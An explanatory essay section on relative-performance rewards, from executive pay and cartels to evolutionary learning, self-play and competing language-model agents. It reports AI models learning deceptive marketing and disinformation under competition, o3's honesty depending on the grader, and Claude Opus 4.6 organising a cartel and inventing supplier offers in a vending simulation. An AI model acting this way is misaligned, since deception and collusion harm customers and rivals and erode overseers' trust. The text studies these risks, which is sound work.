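A board that expects sabotage can choose not to use relative pay. Bloomfield, Guay and Timmermans (2021) built an algorithm that finds a plausible peer group for any firm, so they could identify boards that had good peers available and didn't use them. Most firms' choices were consistent with filtering out luck. The researchers link some firms' decision not to use relative pay to concern about sabotage. Other firms chose a less suitable peer group than the algorithm did, which the researchers associate with executives trying to extract more pay.

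This kind of selection could make relative pay look safer than it is. If the boards with the most to fear from relative pay avoid it, researchers observe it only at firms where it does less damage. Forcing every firm to adopt it could then have larger effects than existing studies suggest. Selection could also make relative pay look more harmful than it is, if boards that already want an aggressive manager are more likely to choose it.

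Bloomfield, Marvão and Spagnolo used illegal cartels to study how firms choose whether to pay managers relative to rivals. They reasoned that such pay is safer for owners when a price-fixing agreement limits managers' freedom to attack competitors. They combined data on convicted cartels with 22,276 yearly observations of 2,026 firms from 1998 to 2014. Of these firms, 106 belonged to a cartel at some point.

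Cartel members were about 60% more likely than other firms to tie their chief executive's pay to performance against named peers. In industries dominated by a few firms, where one firm can do more damage to another, they were about 130% more likely. Cartel members also chose peers with more similar products. Cartel membership was not associated with using indices as the benchmark for pay.

Firms usually keep relative pay once they have it, but they were about five times as likely as usual to drop it when the authorities broke up their cartel. This is the study's best evidence on cause and effect, because a board does not choose the date of a raid. However, firms dropped relative pay in under 2% of the yearly observations, and about 2.5% of those decisions coincided with the end of a cartel, so this evidence rests on no more than a dozen cases.

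The result seems to conflict with the duopoly model, in which relative-profit rewards make collusion harder to sustain, so cartels might be expected to avoid them. Both can hold if the cartel can monitor its members well enough to stop them from cheating, or if the relative part of managers' pay is too small to tempt them. The result could also reflect which cartels get caught. If relative pay makes members cheat, their cartels may collapse and come to light more often, and researchers would then find relative pay among convicted cartels even if it was rare among successful ones. Bloomfield and colleagues acknowledge that they can't rule out a link between relative pay and detection. They also find that cartel membership predicts later use of relative pay, while past use doesn't predict membership, so there is little sign that relative pay drives firms into cartels.

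### Buying rivals

In a duopoly, a firm that buys its only competitor gets a monopoly, so even a manager who cares only about profit would want to make the purchase. With three firms, the purchase may be unprofitable. If three firms share the market from the earlier example, each sells 30 units at a margin of 30 and earns 900. If one buys another, the two remaining firms each sell 40 units and earn 1,600. The seller wants at least the 900 it would have earned by staying independent, so the buyer keeps at most 700, at least 200 less than it earned before. The firm that took no part in the deal earns 700 more.

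But the deal raises the buyer's market share from 33% to 50%, so a manager with a large enough reward for market share would do it.

Ramon Faulí-Oller and Massimo Motta (1996), in *Managerial Incentives for Takeovers*, explain why owners who want profit might still reward a manager for sales. A manager rewarded this way competes aggressively, which reduces rivals' profits and makes them willing to sell for less. As a side effect, the manager may buy rivals even when the purchase loses money. In their model, owners want to reward sales whether firms compete on quantity or on price, unlike in delegation models without takeovers.

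The next table applies this reasoning to the three firms. Only firm 1's manager gets a bonus for each unit sold, and a rival can be bought for what it would earn on its own. Profits are before managers' pay.

| Bonus per unit | Firm 1's profit without a takeover | Price of one rival | Firm 1's profit after buying it | Does the manager buy? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 900 | 900 | 700 | No |
| 10 | 1,031 | 756 | 955 | Yes |
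| 24 | 1,152 | 576 | 1,216 | Yes |

With a bonus of 10, the manager buys the rival even though this costs the owners 76, because the extra sales are worth more to the manager than the lost profit. With a bonus of 24, the rival is cheap enough that the owners gain too. Customers lose in both cases because the margin on each unit rises by a third.

A relative-profit reward can have the opposite effect on takeovers. Suppose firm 1's manager instead maximizes the firm's profit minus the average profit of its competitors. Firm 1 then sells 48 units and earns 1,152, while the other two earn 576 each. If it bought one of them for 576, its profit after the purchase price would rise to 1,224. But the remaining competitor's profit would rise to 900, so the manager's reward would fall from 576 to 324, and the manager would turn down a deal that the owners would want.

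Anand Goel and Anjan Thakor (2010), in *Do Envious CEOs Cause Merger Waves?*, look at comparisons between chief executives rather than between firms. Executives of larger companies earn more, so a chief executive who makes an acquisition can expect a raise. If others envy that raise, they may seek acquisitions of their own, even ones that benefit their shareholders less. Envy can therefore cause a merger made for a good business reason to set off a wave of mergers that lack such a reason.

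The theory predicts that the first buyers in a wave get higher returns for their shareholders, buy smaller targets and win larger pay increases for their top managers than later buyers. Goel and Thakor found all three patterns in merger data. The lower returns for later buyers are weak evidence for envy, because they would also occur if the first buyers took the best targets. The pattern in executives' pay fits the theory more closely, but it doesn't measure envy either.

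There is better evidence that chief executives can be rewarded for growth itself. In *CEO Compensation and Bank Mergers* (2001), Richard Bliss and Richard Rosen studied American banks from 1986 to 1995. Mergers generally raised the acquiring chief executive's pay, even when the bank's share price fell, mainly because the bank was now bigger. Chief executives with more of their pay in shares were less likely to make an acquisition. This doesn't establish that the shares deterred them, because banks with no plans to expand may have preferred to pay in shares.

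Direct tests of Faulí-Oller and Motta's model are hard to find. Feichter and colleagues count acquisitions together with price cuts, alliances and lawsuits as competitive moves. That total could rise even if relative pay made managers less willing to buy a competitor, as it did in the three-firm example.

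## Training many agents together

Boards adopt relative pay deliberately, but someone who trains several agents together can introduce relative rewards by accident, by scoring each agent on its own profit and then copying the most profitable one. This selects for relative success, so agents that share a market can end up competing for rank even though each is scored on absolute profit.

### How copying the winner changes the task

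Suppose the two firms in the Cournot duopoly each sell 40 units at a margin of 40 and earn 1,600. Firm 1 then tries 50 units. The margin falls to 30, so firm 1 earns 1,500 and firm 2 earns 1,200. This is a mistake if firm 1 is judged by absolute profit, but it now earns more than firm 2. A training method that copies the more profitable firm therefore makes firm 2 sell 50 units as well, and both firms then earn 1,000.

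The next experiment goes the same way. If firm 1 moves from 50 to 55 units, it earns 825 and its rival earns 750. Because both firms sell at the same margin, the gap between their profits is

π₁ − π₂ = (q₁ − q₂) × (120 − q₁ − q₂)

As long as the margin is positive, the firm that sells more earns the higher profit. Copying stops when both firms sell 60 units and the margin is zero. If one firm then raises its sales to 70, it loses 700 while its rival loses 600. If it instead cuts back to 50, it earns 500 while its rival earns 600. Either way, the firm that changed does worse than its rival, so the change doesn't spread.

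The cut fails even though it raises the firm's profit from zero to 500. A cut to 30 units would raise the firm's profit to 900, but the rival would earn 1,800. Copying the winner therefore prevents a change that would make both firms richer.

The economist Milton Friedman had argued that profit maximization fairly summarizes what a firm needs to do to survive. Schaffer (1989), in *Are profit-maximisers the best survivors?*, shows that this isn't generally true of firms with market power. A firm that gives up some profit lowers its own chance of survival, but it still has a better chance than its profit-maximizing competitors if it harms them more than itself. Schaffer took this idea, the spite effect, from the biologist W. D. Hamilton, who had shown that natural selection can favour an animal that harms both itself and others if the population isn't very large.

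Biologists usually apply evolutionary stability, the test that picked out overspending in the Tullock contests, to very large populations whose members meet at random in pairs. A deviant there hardly affects the average result of the others. It spreads only if it does well for itself, so every stable strategy is also a Nash equilibrium. Schaffer adapted the definition to small populations in which everyone competes with everyone else. A quantity q* is stable in this sense if, whatever a single deviant does,

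profit of the deviant ≤ profit of a firm that stayed at q*

Schaffer's test compares the deviant's profit with the other firms' profits after the deviation, whereas the Nash test compares it with what the deviant would have earned by not deviating. In the duopoly, 40 units passes only the Nash test and 60 units passes only Schaffer's. Vallee and Yildizoglu explain that a strategy passes Schaffer's test when it is a Nash equilibrium of a game in which each firm tries to beat the average. With two firms, that game uses the relative-profit reward with λ = 1, which also led each firm to produce 60 units.

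Vega-Redondo (1996), in *The evolution of walrasian behavior*, shows that if firms usually imitate success and occasionally experiment, they all sell the competitive quantity in the long run. In the duopoly, one experiment by one firm is enough to move both to that quantity from any other quantity they share. For example, a firm that tries 60 while its rival sells 40 earns 1,200, and the rival earns 800. Both firms have to experiment in the same period to leave 60. If each independently experiments 1% of the time, this happens about once in 10,000 periods.

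The result holds for any number of firms, but firms lose less profit when there are more of them. Twenty firms that each maximize their own profit already sell 114 units together, close to the competitive total of 120.

The result also applies beyond sales. *Submodularity and the Evolution of Walrasian Behavior* (Schipper, 2001) extends it to a class of games that includes rent-seeking contests and the use of common resources. Suppose the units are fishing boats on a shared lake and the margin is what each boat earns after costs. Two fleets that maximize their own profit run 40 boats each, but if they instead copy whichever fleet earned more, they will grow to 60 boats each and make no profit.

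### Vriend's two algorithms

A genetic algorithm is a training method modelled on natural selection. It scores a set of rules, here quantities to sell, and creates the next generation by copying higher-scoring rules more often. It also combines some rules and changes a few at random.

Vriend (2000), in *An Illustration of the Essential Difference between Individual and Social Learning*, compared two ways of using such an algorithm in a Cournot market. In the first, each firm had one rule, and the algorithm selected across firms. In the second, each firm had its own set of rules and its own algorithm to select among them. The first version reached the competitive outcome, and the second reached the Cournot outcome.

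Both versions score a rule by the profit of the firm that uses it, but one compares that profit with other firms' profits, and the other compares it with what the same firm earned using other rules. Suppose the algorithm draws rules to copy in proportion to their profit. When firm 1 sells 50 and firm 2 sells 40, selection across firms compares 1,500 with 1,200, so the rule for 50 gets 56% of the copies. When firm 1 tries both rules on different days against a rival that sells 40, it compares 1,500 with the 1,600 it earned by selling 40, so the rule for 50 gets 48%. The drop in the rival's profit doesn't affect this second comparison. *On Two Types of GA-Learning*, a 2002 paper on the same two methods, adds that researchers often neglect the difference.

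Jasmina Arifovic had found in 1994 that both kinds of learning lead to the competitive outcome. Arifovic and Maschek varied the algorithms and the market in new simulations, reported in *Revisiting Individual Evolutionary Learning in the Cobweb Model* (2006). They concluded that Vriend's Cournot result came from the way he scored the rules, combined with a particular cost function.

Vallee and Yildizoglu trace the disagreement mainly to the scoring. In Arifovic's method, a firm scores all its rules at the last period's price, including the rules it didn't use. If both firms have just sold 40 units at a margin of 40, the rule to sell 50 gets a score of 50 × 40 = 2,000, although selling 50 would have earned only 1,500. Larger quantities keep scoring higher until the margin reaches zero. The firm ends up at the competitive outcome without comparing itself with a rival, because it overlooks its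 own effect on the price. If it scores rules only on the profit they brought in when used, it can discover that effect and moves towards the Cournot outcome.

They tested this with 20 simulated firms in a market where the competitive price was 74.2 and the Cournot price was 82.1. When firms scored rules at the last period's price, the market quickly reached the competitive price. When they scored rules on actual profit, the price generally approached the Cournot price if firms traded for 50 or 100 periods between rounds of selection. When selection happened after every period, firms had too little experience with each rule. Firms that always played the rule with the best record tended to overshoot and sell too little.

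These simulations used a simple algorithm and ordinary rising costs, so Vriend's result doesn't seem to depend on his exact set-up. But all the firms began with quantities between about 8.6 and 9.2 units, a range barely wider than the gap between the two equilibria at 8.7 and 9.1. The simulations therefore show which of two neighbouring outcomes the firms move towards, but give little evidence about firms that start far away. The result for selection across firms is undisputed, and *Convergence in the finite Cournot oligopoly with social and individual learning*, the published version of this work, notes that Arifovic and Maschek confirmed it.

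The argument about scoring also applies outside genetic algorithms. A trading program that learns from recorded prices makes the same error as Arifovic's firms if its trades are large enough to move the market. It can learn to buy too much even though it is rewarded for absolute profit and has no rivals to beat.

### Can the race be stopped?

In theory, a tiny difference between the firms is enough to disrupt the race to sell more. Suppose firm 1 receives a fixed bonus of 50 in every period. If both firms sell 60 units and firm 1 cuts back to 59, the margin rises to 1. Firm 1 collects 59 + 50 = 109, while firm 2 earns 60. Firm 2 then copies the cut, although firm 1 earned more only because of the bonus. Apesteguia, Huck and colleagues (2007) prove in *Imitation and the Evolution of Walrasian Behavior* that with any such difference, and fine enough steps between quantities, imitating firms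 can spend part of the time at any common quantity. In their computer simulations, the difference raised profits by more than 35%.

People behaved differently in an experiment that put 45 students in groups of three for 60 rounds. The price was again 120 minus total sales, and production cost nothing. Profit maximizers would have sold 30 units each, and the competitive quantity was 40 each. The students didn't know how the market worked, but after each round they saw what the others had chosen and earned. In about half of the groups, one player also got a bonus of 50 a round.

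The bonus made no significant difference. Players sold 34.1 units on average without it and 34.7 with it, and profits in both cases were about 40% below the Cournot level. The most common choice was 40, the largest allowed, so some players may have chosen it just because it was the end of the scale. But Apesteguia and colleagues cite two earlier experiments in which players knew enough to find the most profitable reply, and those players also competed harder once they could see their rivals' results.

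*Imitation of Successful Behavior in Cournot Markets* (Bosch-Domènech and Vriend, 1999), however, reports a similar experiment in which players were "rather reluctant to imitate". A training algorithm will copy the winner if it is programmed to.

Copying also protects the copier. In an experiment by Duersch and colleagues, people played a Cournot duopoly against several computer programs and, on average, easily beat all of them except the one that copied the more successful player. Suppose a copier starts at 40 units. Its opponent can get at most 400 ahead in profit, by selling 60. The copier then sells 60 too, and the opponent can never get ahead again. If the opponent cares about its own profit, it does best to cut back to 30, and the copier then earns twice as much as the opponent.

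*Evolving Rules* (Ding, Weidenholzer and Zhang, 2025) shows that firms that copy others need not drive out profit maximizers. In its model, a firm either copies the quantity that earned the most in the last period or chooses the most profitable reply to what its rivals last sold. Firms occasionally review their method and may switch to one with a better record, measured by the average profit since its user adopted it.

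Suppose two copiers have each sold 60 units per period and earned nothing for nine periods. One switches methods by mistake and cuts back to 30 units, which earns it 900. The other earns 1,800 in that period, but its average over ten periods is 180. The switcher's method now has the better record, so the other copier may adopt it. If it does, both firms then settle at 40 units.

Ding and colleagues find that both outcomes can last if firms make mistakes about methods less often than about quantities. Either every firm copies and sells the competitive quantity, or every firm maximizes profit and sells the Cournot quantity. If both kinds of mistake are equally common, copiers can settle on a range of other quantities, which may include the collusive one when there are three or more firms. These results describe what happens as mistakes become extremely rare, so they don't predict how long a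 real training run would spend in each state. They do suggest that the length of the record matters when a designer compares agents, because a long record includes the periods of low profit that spiteful behaviour caused.

Selection can also lead to collusion when the rules are more flexible. In *Axelrod Meets Cournot*, Dixon, Wallis and Moss (2002) studied a duopoly in which each rule sets a firm's output according to what the other firm sold before. As successful rules became more common, the population tended strongly towards collusion or near-collusion, as long as the process wasn't too noisy. This is probably because a rule that limits output whenever its rival does earns well against copies of itself. Two such firms that sell 30 units each make 1,800, more than two aggressive ones can.

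### Population-based training

Researchers at DeepMind introduced population-based training in 2017. The method trains many copies of a model at once, each with its own settings, such as how much to adjust the model after each result. It periodically replaces weak copies with duplicates of strong ones and slightly changes the duplicates' settings. If each copy trains in its own simulation, the copies can't harm one another, and comparing them doesn't change the task.

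The spite effect returns when the copies trade with each other. Suppose a designer pairs N agents at random in duopolies and keeps those that earn more than the average of the others. Each agent's sales then harm only one of the N − 1 others, so, as with a peer benchmark, selection works like a relative-profit reward with

λ = 1 / (N − 1)

and the earlier formula, q = 120 / (3 − λ), gives the quantity at which it stops.

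| Agents in the population | Equivalent λ | Units per firm | Profit per firm |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 1 | 60 | 0 |
| 4 | 1/3 | 45 | 1,350 |
| 10 | 1/9 | 41.5 | 1,534 |
| 100 | 1/99 | 40.1 | 1,595 |

Rewarding relative performance in a large population therefore comes close to rewarding absolute profit if the agents are spread across many small markets, but not if they all share one market, because each agent's extra sales then lower the profits of everyone it is compared with.

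In practice, agents also learn between rounds of selection. If each one adjusts its sales to raise its own profit, learning pulls the two firms towards 40 units while selection pulls them towards 60. They will presumably end up in between, depending on how often the designer copies the winner.

The same thing could happen with language models. Suppose a company lets several versions of a model run competing shops in one simulated town, and keeps the version with the most money at the end. Each version is scored only on its own money, but one that damages the town's trade can still win if it hurts its own trade less than its rivals'. GRPO has the same weakness when the runs in a group share a market.

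### Self-play with a winner and a loser

In self-play, an agent trains against copies of itself. This works well for chess, where the only goal is to win. In trade, a reward of 1 for finishing ahead and 0 for finishing behind doesn't reflect joint gains. Suppose a deal would bring an agent $10 and its partner $15. An agent rewarded for profit should accept unless it can get better terms. An agent rewarded only for finishing ahead should refuse, because the deal would put it $5 behind, unless it expects to make up the difference later.

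In the duopoly, win-or-lose self-play again leads each firm to sell 60 units, because that is the only quantity at which neither firm can get ahead of the other by changing its sales.

Developers now train language models this way. In 2025, Bo Liu, Leon Guertler and colleagues published SPIRAL, a method in which a model plays copies of itself at tic-tac-toe, simplified poker and a negotiation game about trading resources. They treated all three games as zero-sum. They aimed to improve reasoning, and reported that the trained models also got better at mathematics.

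The improvement in mathematics shows that habits learned in such games can carry over to other tasks, but finding out whether rivalry does would need a separate test in which the models could gain by cooperating. A model might also learn to compete only when it thinks somebody is scoring it on winning. This is a real possibility because, in the 2026 experiments on OpenAI's o3 checkpoints, the model's honesty came to depend on what it had learned about the grader.

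Self-play has another problem when strategies beat each other in a circle, as in rock-paper-scissors. Duersch and colleagues prove that an opponent can exploit a copier without limit only if the game, scored on relative payoffs, contains a circle of this kind. An agent trained against its latest copy can cycle through such strategies, beating its previous version each time without improving. Keeping older versions as opponents helps, because an agent that now plays scissors must still face older versions that play rock.

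### Dumping by firms trained on profit

An agent trained only on absolute profit can also compete for market share, if share brings in money. *Simulating the Economic Impact of Rationality through Reinforcement Learning and Agent-Based Modelling* (Brusatin, Padoan and colleagues, 2024) found this in a simulated economy with 1,000 workers, a bank, 20 makers of machinery and 100 firms that sold consumer goods. The researchers replaced between one and 20 of the consumer-goods firms with learning programs. Each program's reward was its profit, with a penalty for bankruptcy. The other consumer-goods firms followed a fixed rule, moving their prices towards the market average and their output towards demand.

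The programs learned different strategies depending on how much consumers shopped around. When each consumer visited only two firms, a single learning firm produced very little and charged extremely high prices, since some customers had nowhere cheaper to go. When consumers visited five, it kept its price just below its competitors' and sold far more than they did. This strategy, which Brusatin and colleagues call dumping, won the firm a large share of the market and made rule-following firms more likely to go bankrupt.

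The firm was undercutting its competitors at a profit, whereas the word "dumping" suggests selling at a loss to ruin them. It observed only how its price compared with the average and how its output compared with demand, and its reward included no term for other firms' failure, so the bankruptcies were probably a side effect. A firm rewarded for market share would have had a reason to keep cutting its price even after it began selling at a loss.

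Dumping also depended on having unsophisticated rivals. When three or more firms learned together and shared one policy (a single table of what to do in each situation), they stopped dumping, charged about the market price and sold moderate amounts, and their profits fell sharply. When each firm had its own policy, three firms could continue dumping, while in larger groups some firms dumped and others charged the market price. With 15 or more firms, a third group sold little at high prices. Profits were higher than with a shared policy, even though the firms couldn't communicate.

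Total output rose in every version, but the economy became more stable only where learning firms mostly charged the market price, and less stable where they dumped. The separate policies look better if judged by profit alone, but that measure leaves out the bankruptcies.

### What a designer can change

The obvious remedy for harmful rivalry is a different reward. But if the designer still copies the best of several agents in one market, many changes to the reward make no difference. Subtracting an external benchmark lowers every score by the same amount, so the order stays the same. Adding a fraction w of the rival's profit to each firm's score doesn't change the order either, because the gap between the two scores is then

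(π₁ + wπ₂) − (π₂ + wπ₁) = (1 − w)(π₁ − π₂)

If a designer wants gentler competition and sets w at ½, two firms that learn to maximize this score will each sell about 34 units, fewer than at the Cournot equilibrium. If the designer instead copies whichever firm scores higher, both will end up selling 60 units, because the firm with the higher profit still has the higher score for any w below 1.

A cap on profit does somewhat better. Suppose profit above 1,000 adds nothing to the reward and both firms sell 40 units. A firm that moves to 50 no longer comes first, because both firms are still above the cap. But a firm that jumps to 60 earns 1,200 and pushes its rival down to 800, so it comes first and the firms start racing to sell more again.

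The table compares the designer's main options. The first four change the reward, and their entries apply only if each agent learns from its own score. The last two change which results the designer compares.

| Option | What it prevents | What it still permits | Has anyone tested it? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Absolute profit | Paying to harm a rival just to get ahead | Collusion, undercutting, and any harm that brings in money | Yes, in simulated markets |
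| Capped profit | Most acquisition beyond the cap | Harming rivals to reach the cap or stay above it | Direct tests in shared markets are hard to find |
| External benchmark | Credit for a rising market | Everything that absolute profit permits | Yes, on fund managers, with mixed results |
| Chosen weight on others' profit | Collusion if the whole of a rival's profit counts against the agent, or spite if none of it does | Spite in the first case, collusion in the second | Mostly in theory and in studies of executives' pay |
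| Fixed opponents | Gains from harming the agents under comparison | Exploiting the opponents' habits | Partly, with single learners among rule-following firms |
| Selection within each agent | The spite effect | Collusion, and errors about one's own effect on the price | Yes, in simulated markets, with some dispute |

With fixed opponents, each candidate plays the same rivals in a separate simulation, so no candidate can win by harming another. The best strategy then depends heavily on the choice of opponents. Against a rival that always sells 40 units, the most profitable quantity is 40. Against a rival that always responds with its own most profitable quantity, it is 60, because the rival cuts its output to 30 and the candidate earns 1,800. A designer could train a bully this way while rewarding only profit. A strategy may also fail against different opponents. The dumping firm's strategy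 worked against rule-followers but stopped working once several firms with a shared policy were learning.

Selection within each agent avoids the spite effect more directly, but it has drawbacks. Each agent has to learn from its own experience instead of copying the best agents, and Vallee and Yildizoglu's firms needed many periods of trading between rounds of selection. It also doesn't protect buyers, because agents that learn separately may learn to collude. Selection across agents would usually break up that collusion if each agent's rule is a fixed quantity.

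Before using a training method on a complicated market, a designer could test it on the duopoly, where the answers are known. Agents that settle near 40 units are maximizing their own profit, and agents that settle near 30 are colluding. If they settle near 60, either the method compares them with each other or they are ignoring their own effect on the price. To tell which, the designer can train several candidates separately, each against a rival that always sells 40. They will settle at 40 if the comparison was the cause. If they are ignoring their effect on the price, they will expand until they sell 80 units and the margin is zero.

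## What language-model agents do when they compete

The learning firms in the previous section could choose only a price or a quantity. A language model that runs a business can also lie about its product, write to a competitor or propose a cartel. Some researchers train language models to compete by rewarding them for winning. Others leave the model unchanged and give it a goal in a prompt, the written instructions it receives before it starts. A prompted model's behaviour reflects habits from its earlier training, so it is weaker evidence of what a model learns from a reward.

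### A vote between two sales pitches

In *Moloch's Bargain*, El and Zou (2025) trained two small language models, Qwen3-8B and Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, to win over an audience. The title alludes to an essay by the blogger Scott Alexander about competition that leaves everyone worse off.

In the sales task, the model reads an Amazon product description and writes two pitches for the product. Twenty simulated customers then read both and choose which pitch they would buy from. Another language model, GPT-4o-mini, plays every customer from a short biography, such as that of a washed-up actor or Dorothy from *The Wizard of Oz*. In rejection fine-tuning, the researchers train the model on the pitch that the majority prefers, along with the reasoning the model wrote before it, and discard the other pitch. A second method, text feedback, also trains the model to predict what each customer thought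 of the two pitches.

The other two tasks work the same way. In one, agents write campaign statements based on candidates' biographies, and in the other, they write social media posts based on news articles. Each task used 1,024 items for training and another 1,024 for testing.

The training signal was therefore a head-to-head choice, a rank-based reward with two pitches and one winner. A pitch that 11 of the 20 customers preferred counted as much as one that all 20 preferred. The customers also had to buy one of the two products, so one pitch could gain a sale only if the other lost one.

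The same model wrote both pitches, each without seeing the other. As with the separate runs in a GRPO group, neither could harm its competitor, so the model couldn't learn sabotage. It learned to write pitches that customers preferred to its own alternatives. Scoring each pitch by how much customers liked it on its own would generally have favoured the same pitches, so the experiment doesn't isolate the effect of making the reward relative.

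The prompt also told the sales model to stay true to the product description, and the other two tasks had similar instructions, but the training rewarded the models only for being chosen.

### What 6.3% and 14.0% measure

El and Zou summarize the sales result as a 6.3% increase in sales with a 14.0% rise in deceptive marketing. The two figures come from different training methods. To measure sales, they had customers choose between pitches from the trained model and pitches from the same model before training. To measure deception, they asked GPT-4o whether each pitch involved conduct that would probably count as unfair or deceptive under American consumer law. These are the results for Llama:

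| Training method | Share of choices won against the untrained model | Deceptive pitches before training | Deceptive pitches after training | Relative rise |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rejection fine-tuning | 56.3% | 2.28% | 2.41% | 5.7% |
| Text feedback | 55.9% | 2.28% | 2.60% | 14.0% |

The 6.3% is 6.3 percentage points above an even split. Every customer had to buy something, so this is a gain in market share, and total sales didn't grow.

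The summary of the election task also combines results from different models and training methods. The 4.9-point gain in votes comes from Llama with text feedback, but the rises of 22.3% in disinformation and 12.5% in populist language reported with it come from Qwen with rejection fine-tuning, which gained only 2.4 points. The social media figures both come from Qwen with text feedback, which gained 7.5 points while disinformation rose by 188.6%.

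The 14.0% increase is based on very few pitches. Across three runs of the check, GPT-4o flagged an average of about 23 of 1,024 pitches before training and 27 after. The whole difference comes from one run, which flagged 18 pitches before training and 28 after. The other two runs each flagged 26 before and 26 after.

Better evidence comes from a second set of simulated customers, described only by age, sex, education, income and whether they lived in a city. After training with this audience and text feedback, Llama's rate of deceptive pitches rose from 2.44% to 3.58%, or from about 25 pitches to 37. Every check after training flagged more pitches than any check before training.

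Published technical criticism of the paper is hard to find. A commenter on Language Log's *"Moloch's bargain"?* mocked the "spurious precision" of the 188.6% figure. The decimal is unnecessary, but the complaint applies better to the 14.0% figure, because the 188.6% result is one of the steadier ones. All three checks after training gave rates between 4.7% and 4.9%.

GPT-4o counted any number that wasn't in the source as disinformation, so it would flag a true figure from the model's general knowledge but miss an invented quotation without numbers. On this measure, Qwen's misleading posts rose from 17 to 49 out of 1,024. One changed the death toll of a bombing from 78 to 80. The test for populism looked for phrases such as "take back", which a candidate might well have used anyway.

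### Winning without lying, and lying without winning

For each audience, El and Zou made 20 comparisons, covering two models, two training methods and five kinds of misbehaviour. Misbehaviour increased in 18 of the 20 with the first audience and in 13 with the second. Deceptive sales pitches and populist language increased in every comparison with both audiences. The results for disinformation and encouraging dangerous behaviour depended much more on the audience. With the second audience, election disinformation didn't change on average.

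In some results, deception and success did not rise together. With rejection fine-tuning and the first audience, the share of Qwen's sales pitches that were deceptive rose from 0.91% to 1.43%, but the model won only 50.1% of choices against its untrained version. On social media, Llama won between 52% and 53% of choices, while the share of its posts with unsupported numbers fell from 7.8% to 6.6% with rejection fine-tuning and to 5.5% with text feedback.

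El and Zou report a strong positive correlation between winning and misbehaviour in eight of ten cases. But each case has at most three data points, one for the untrained model and one for each of its two trained versions. If training raises both winning and misbehaviour for any reason, three such points will usually show a correlation.

A simple calculation shows how far voting could spread false claims. Let p be the fraction of pitches that contain a false claim, and let w be the chance that such a pitch beats an honest one. A pair contains two false pitches with probability p² and one of each with probability 2p(1 − p). Among the winning pitches, the fraction with a false claim is therefore

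p² + 2p(1 − p)w = p + p(1 − p)(2w − 1)

For Llama, p is 2.28%. If pitches with false claims win 57% of the time, 2.6% of winning pitches contain one, which is the rate Llama reached with text feedback. So even a weak customer preference for such pitches would produce a rise that large.

The formula also sets an upper limit. If false claims always win, w is 1 and the rate roughly doubles. Qwen's untrained rate of unsupported numbers on social media was 1.66%, so at most 3.3% of the winning posts should contain one. But the trained model averaged 4.0% with rejection fine-tuning and 4.8% with text feedback. One of the three rejection fine-tuning checks was just under the limit, but the text-feedback results were all well above it.

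A model that only imitated the winning posts would not exceed the limit. Perhaps training made Qwen write in a more detailed style, and details tend to include numbers. El and Zou compare each trained model with the model before training, so they can't separate the effect of the votes from that of further training in general. Comparing each trained model with a copy trained on randomly chosen posts would help. If the copy's error rate also rose, competition would explain only part of the increase.

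### Customers who never receive the product

The simulated customers chose between two pitches but never received the product. They couldn't discover that a phone case wasn't silicone and return it, so a false claim could win a sale with no risk of losing one later.

Suppose two sellers split 100 customers evenly and earn $10 on each sale. A false claim raises one seller's sales from 50 to 56. If a customer returns the product, the seller loses $5 instead of earning $10. When a fraction r of the buyers return it, profit is

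56 × 10 − 56 × r × 15 = 560 − 840r

The honest seller earned $500, so lying is more profitable only if fewer than about 7% of buyers return the product. A reward based on market share at the moment of sale would favour lying at any return rate, but so would one based on the seller's own number of sales, which involves no comparison with rivals. The timing of the measurement can therefore matter as much as whether the reward is relative.

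El and Zou also note that real users can draw on outside knowledge and penalize fabrications, and they suggest testing whether this would reduce the problem. But if people leave their shopping to AI assistants, simulated customers will be a fairly good model of the real ones.

*Understanding and Reducing Misalignment in Persuasion Optimization* (2026) reports that a model optimized only for persuasion through reinforcement learning can develop misaligned behaviour without being instructed to misbehave, and that safeguards can reduce the risk. This suggests that rivalry may be less essential to El and Zou's result, although persuasion is often measured by asking people to choose between two texts, which is itself a form of competition.

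El and Zou showed 38 people pairs of pitches for 49 products. The participants preferred the pitch from Llama trained with text feedback in 520 of 925 choices (56.2%), very close to the 55.9% in the simulation. This makes it less likely that the simulated result came only from GPT-4o-mini favoring a style of writing like its own. The result is probably less certain than the published p-value of 0.00016 implies, because the statistical test treated the choices as independent even though each participant made about two dozen of them and about 19 people judged each pair. The result also doesn't establish that false claims persuaded people, since the pitches differed in other ways and few contained a false claim.

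El and Zou also tried to train GPT-4o-mini through OpenAI's fine-tuning service, which rejected the election task as unsafe but accepted the sales and social media tasks. In the sales task, the model won 58% of choices after rejection fine-tuning.

### Rival vending machines

Vending-Bench Arena is a competitive version of Andon Labs' vending-machine simulation, described in the first section. The prompt gives the models an absolute goal, to end with as much money as possible, and nobody trains them on the outcome. According to the Japanese technology site TechFeed, each model starts with $500, and a run takes 3,000 to 6,000 messages.

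In the Arena, several models run machines at the same location. They can email each other, trade goods, transfer money and report a competitor to the management. They know that their competitors are AI systems, but human pseudonyms hide which model runs which machine. Customers nearly always buy from the cheapest machine, so prices can fall quickly.

The goal of absolute profit alone can lead sellers both to form a cartel and to betray it, as a small example shows. Suppose three machines sell cans that cost the sellers $1 each. Every day, ninety customers buy one can each from the cheapest machine, dividing evenly if prices are equal.

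| Prices | First machine's daily profit | Each competitor's daily profit |
|---|---|---|
| All charge $2 | $30 | $30 |
| The first charges $1.90 and the others $2 | $81 | $0 |
| All charge $1.90 | $27 | $27 |
| All charge $1 | $0 | $0 |

All three machines earn more if they agree to charge $2 instead of undercutting each other. Each also gains $51 on the day it breaks the agreement. If the competitors then match its new price, it earns $3 a day less than it did under the agreement, so it loses the $51 over 17 days. If they cut their prices to cost, it earns $30 a day less, so cheating is profitable only on the last two days of the competition.

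An agent that seeks only money may propose a cartel, keep to it while competitors can still punish cheating, and break it near the end of the year. It may cheat much earlier if it expects a mild response. If all the agents foresee the betrayal at the end, they may not trust one another in the first place.

If each agent is instead rewarded for its own profit minus the average profit of the other two, an agreement among all three is worth nothing to any of them, as in the earlier zero-sum duopoly, but breaking it is worth 81 on the first day. An agent with this reward might still propose a cartel so that the others raise their prices and it can undercut them. An observer therefore can't tell from a record of cartels formed and broken which of the two goals an agent is pursuing.

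### Cartels, threats and dependent customers

Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6 organized the first widely reported cartel among language-model agents in early 2026. According to Inc., it competed with Gemini 3 Pro, GPT-5.2 and the older Claude Opus 4.5, and wrote to them to set up the cartel. It also bargained with a supplier by quoting lower offers from other distributors, which Andon Labs says the model had made up.

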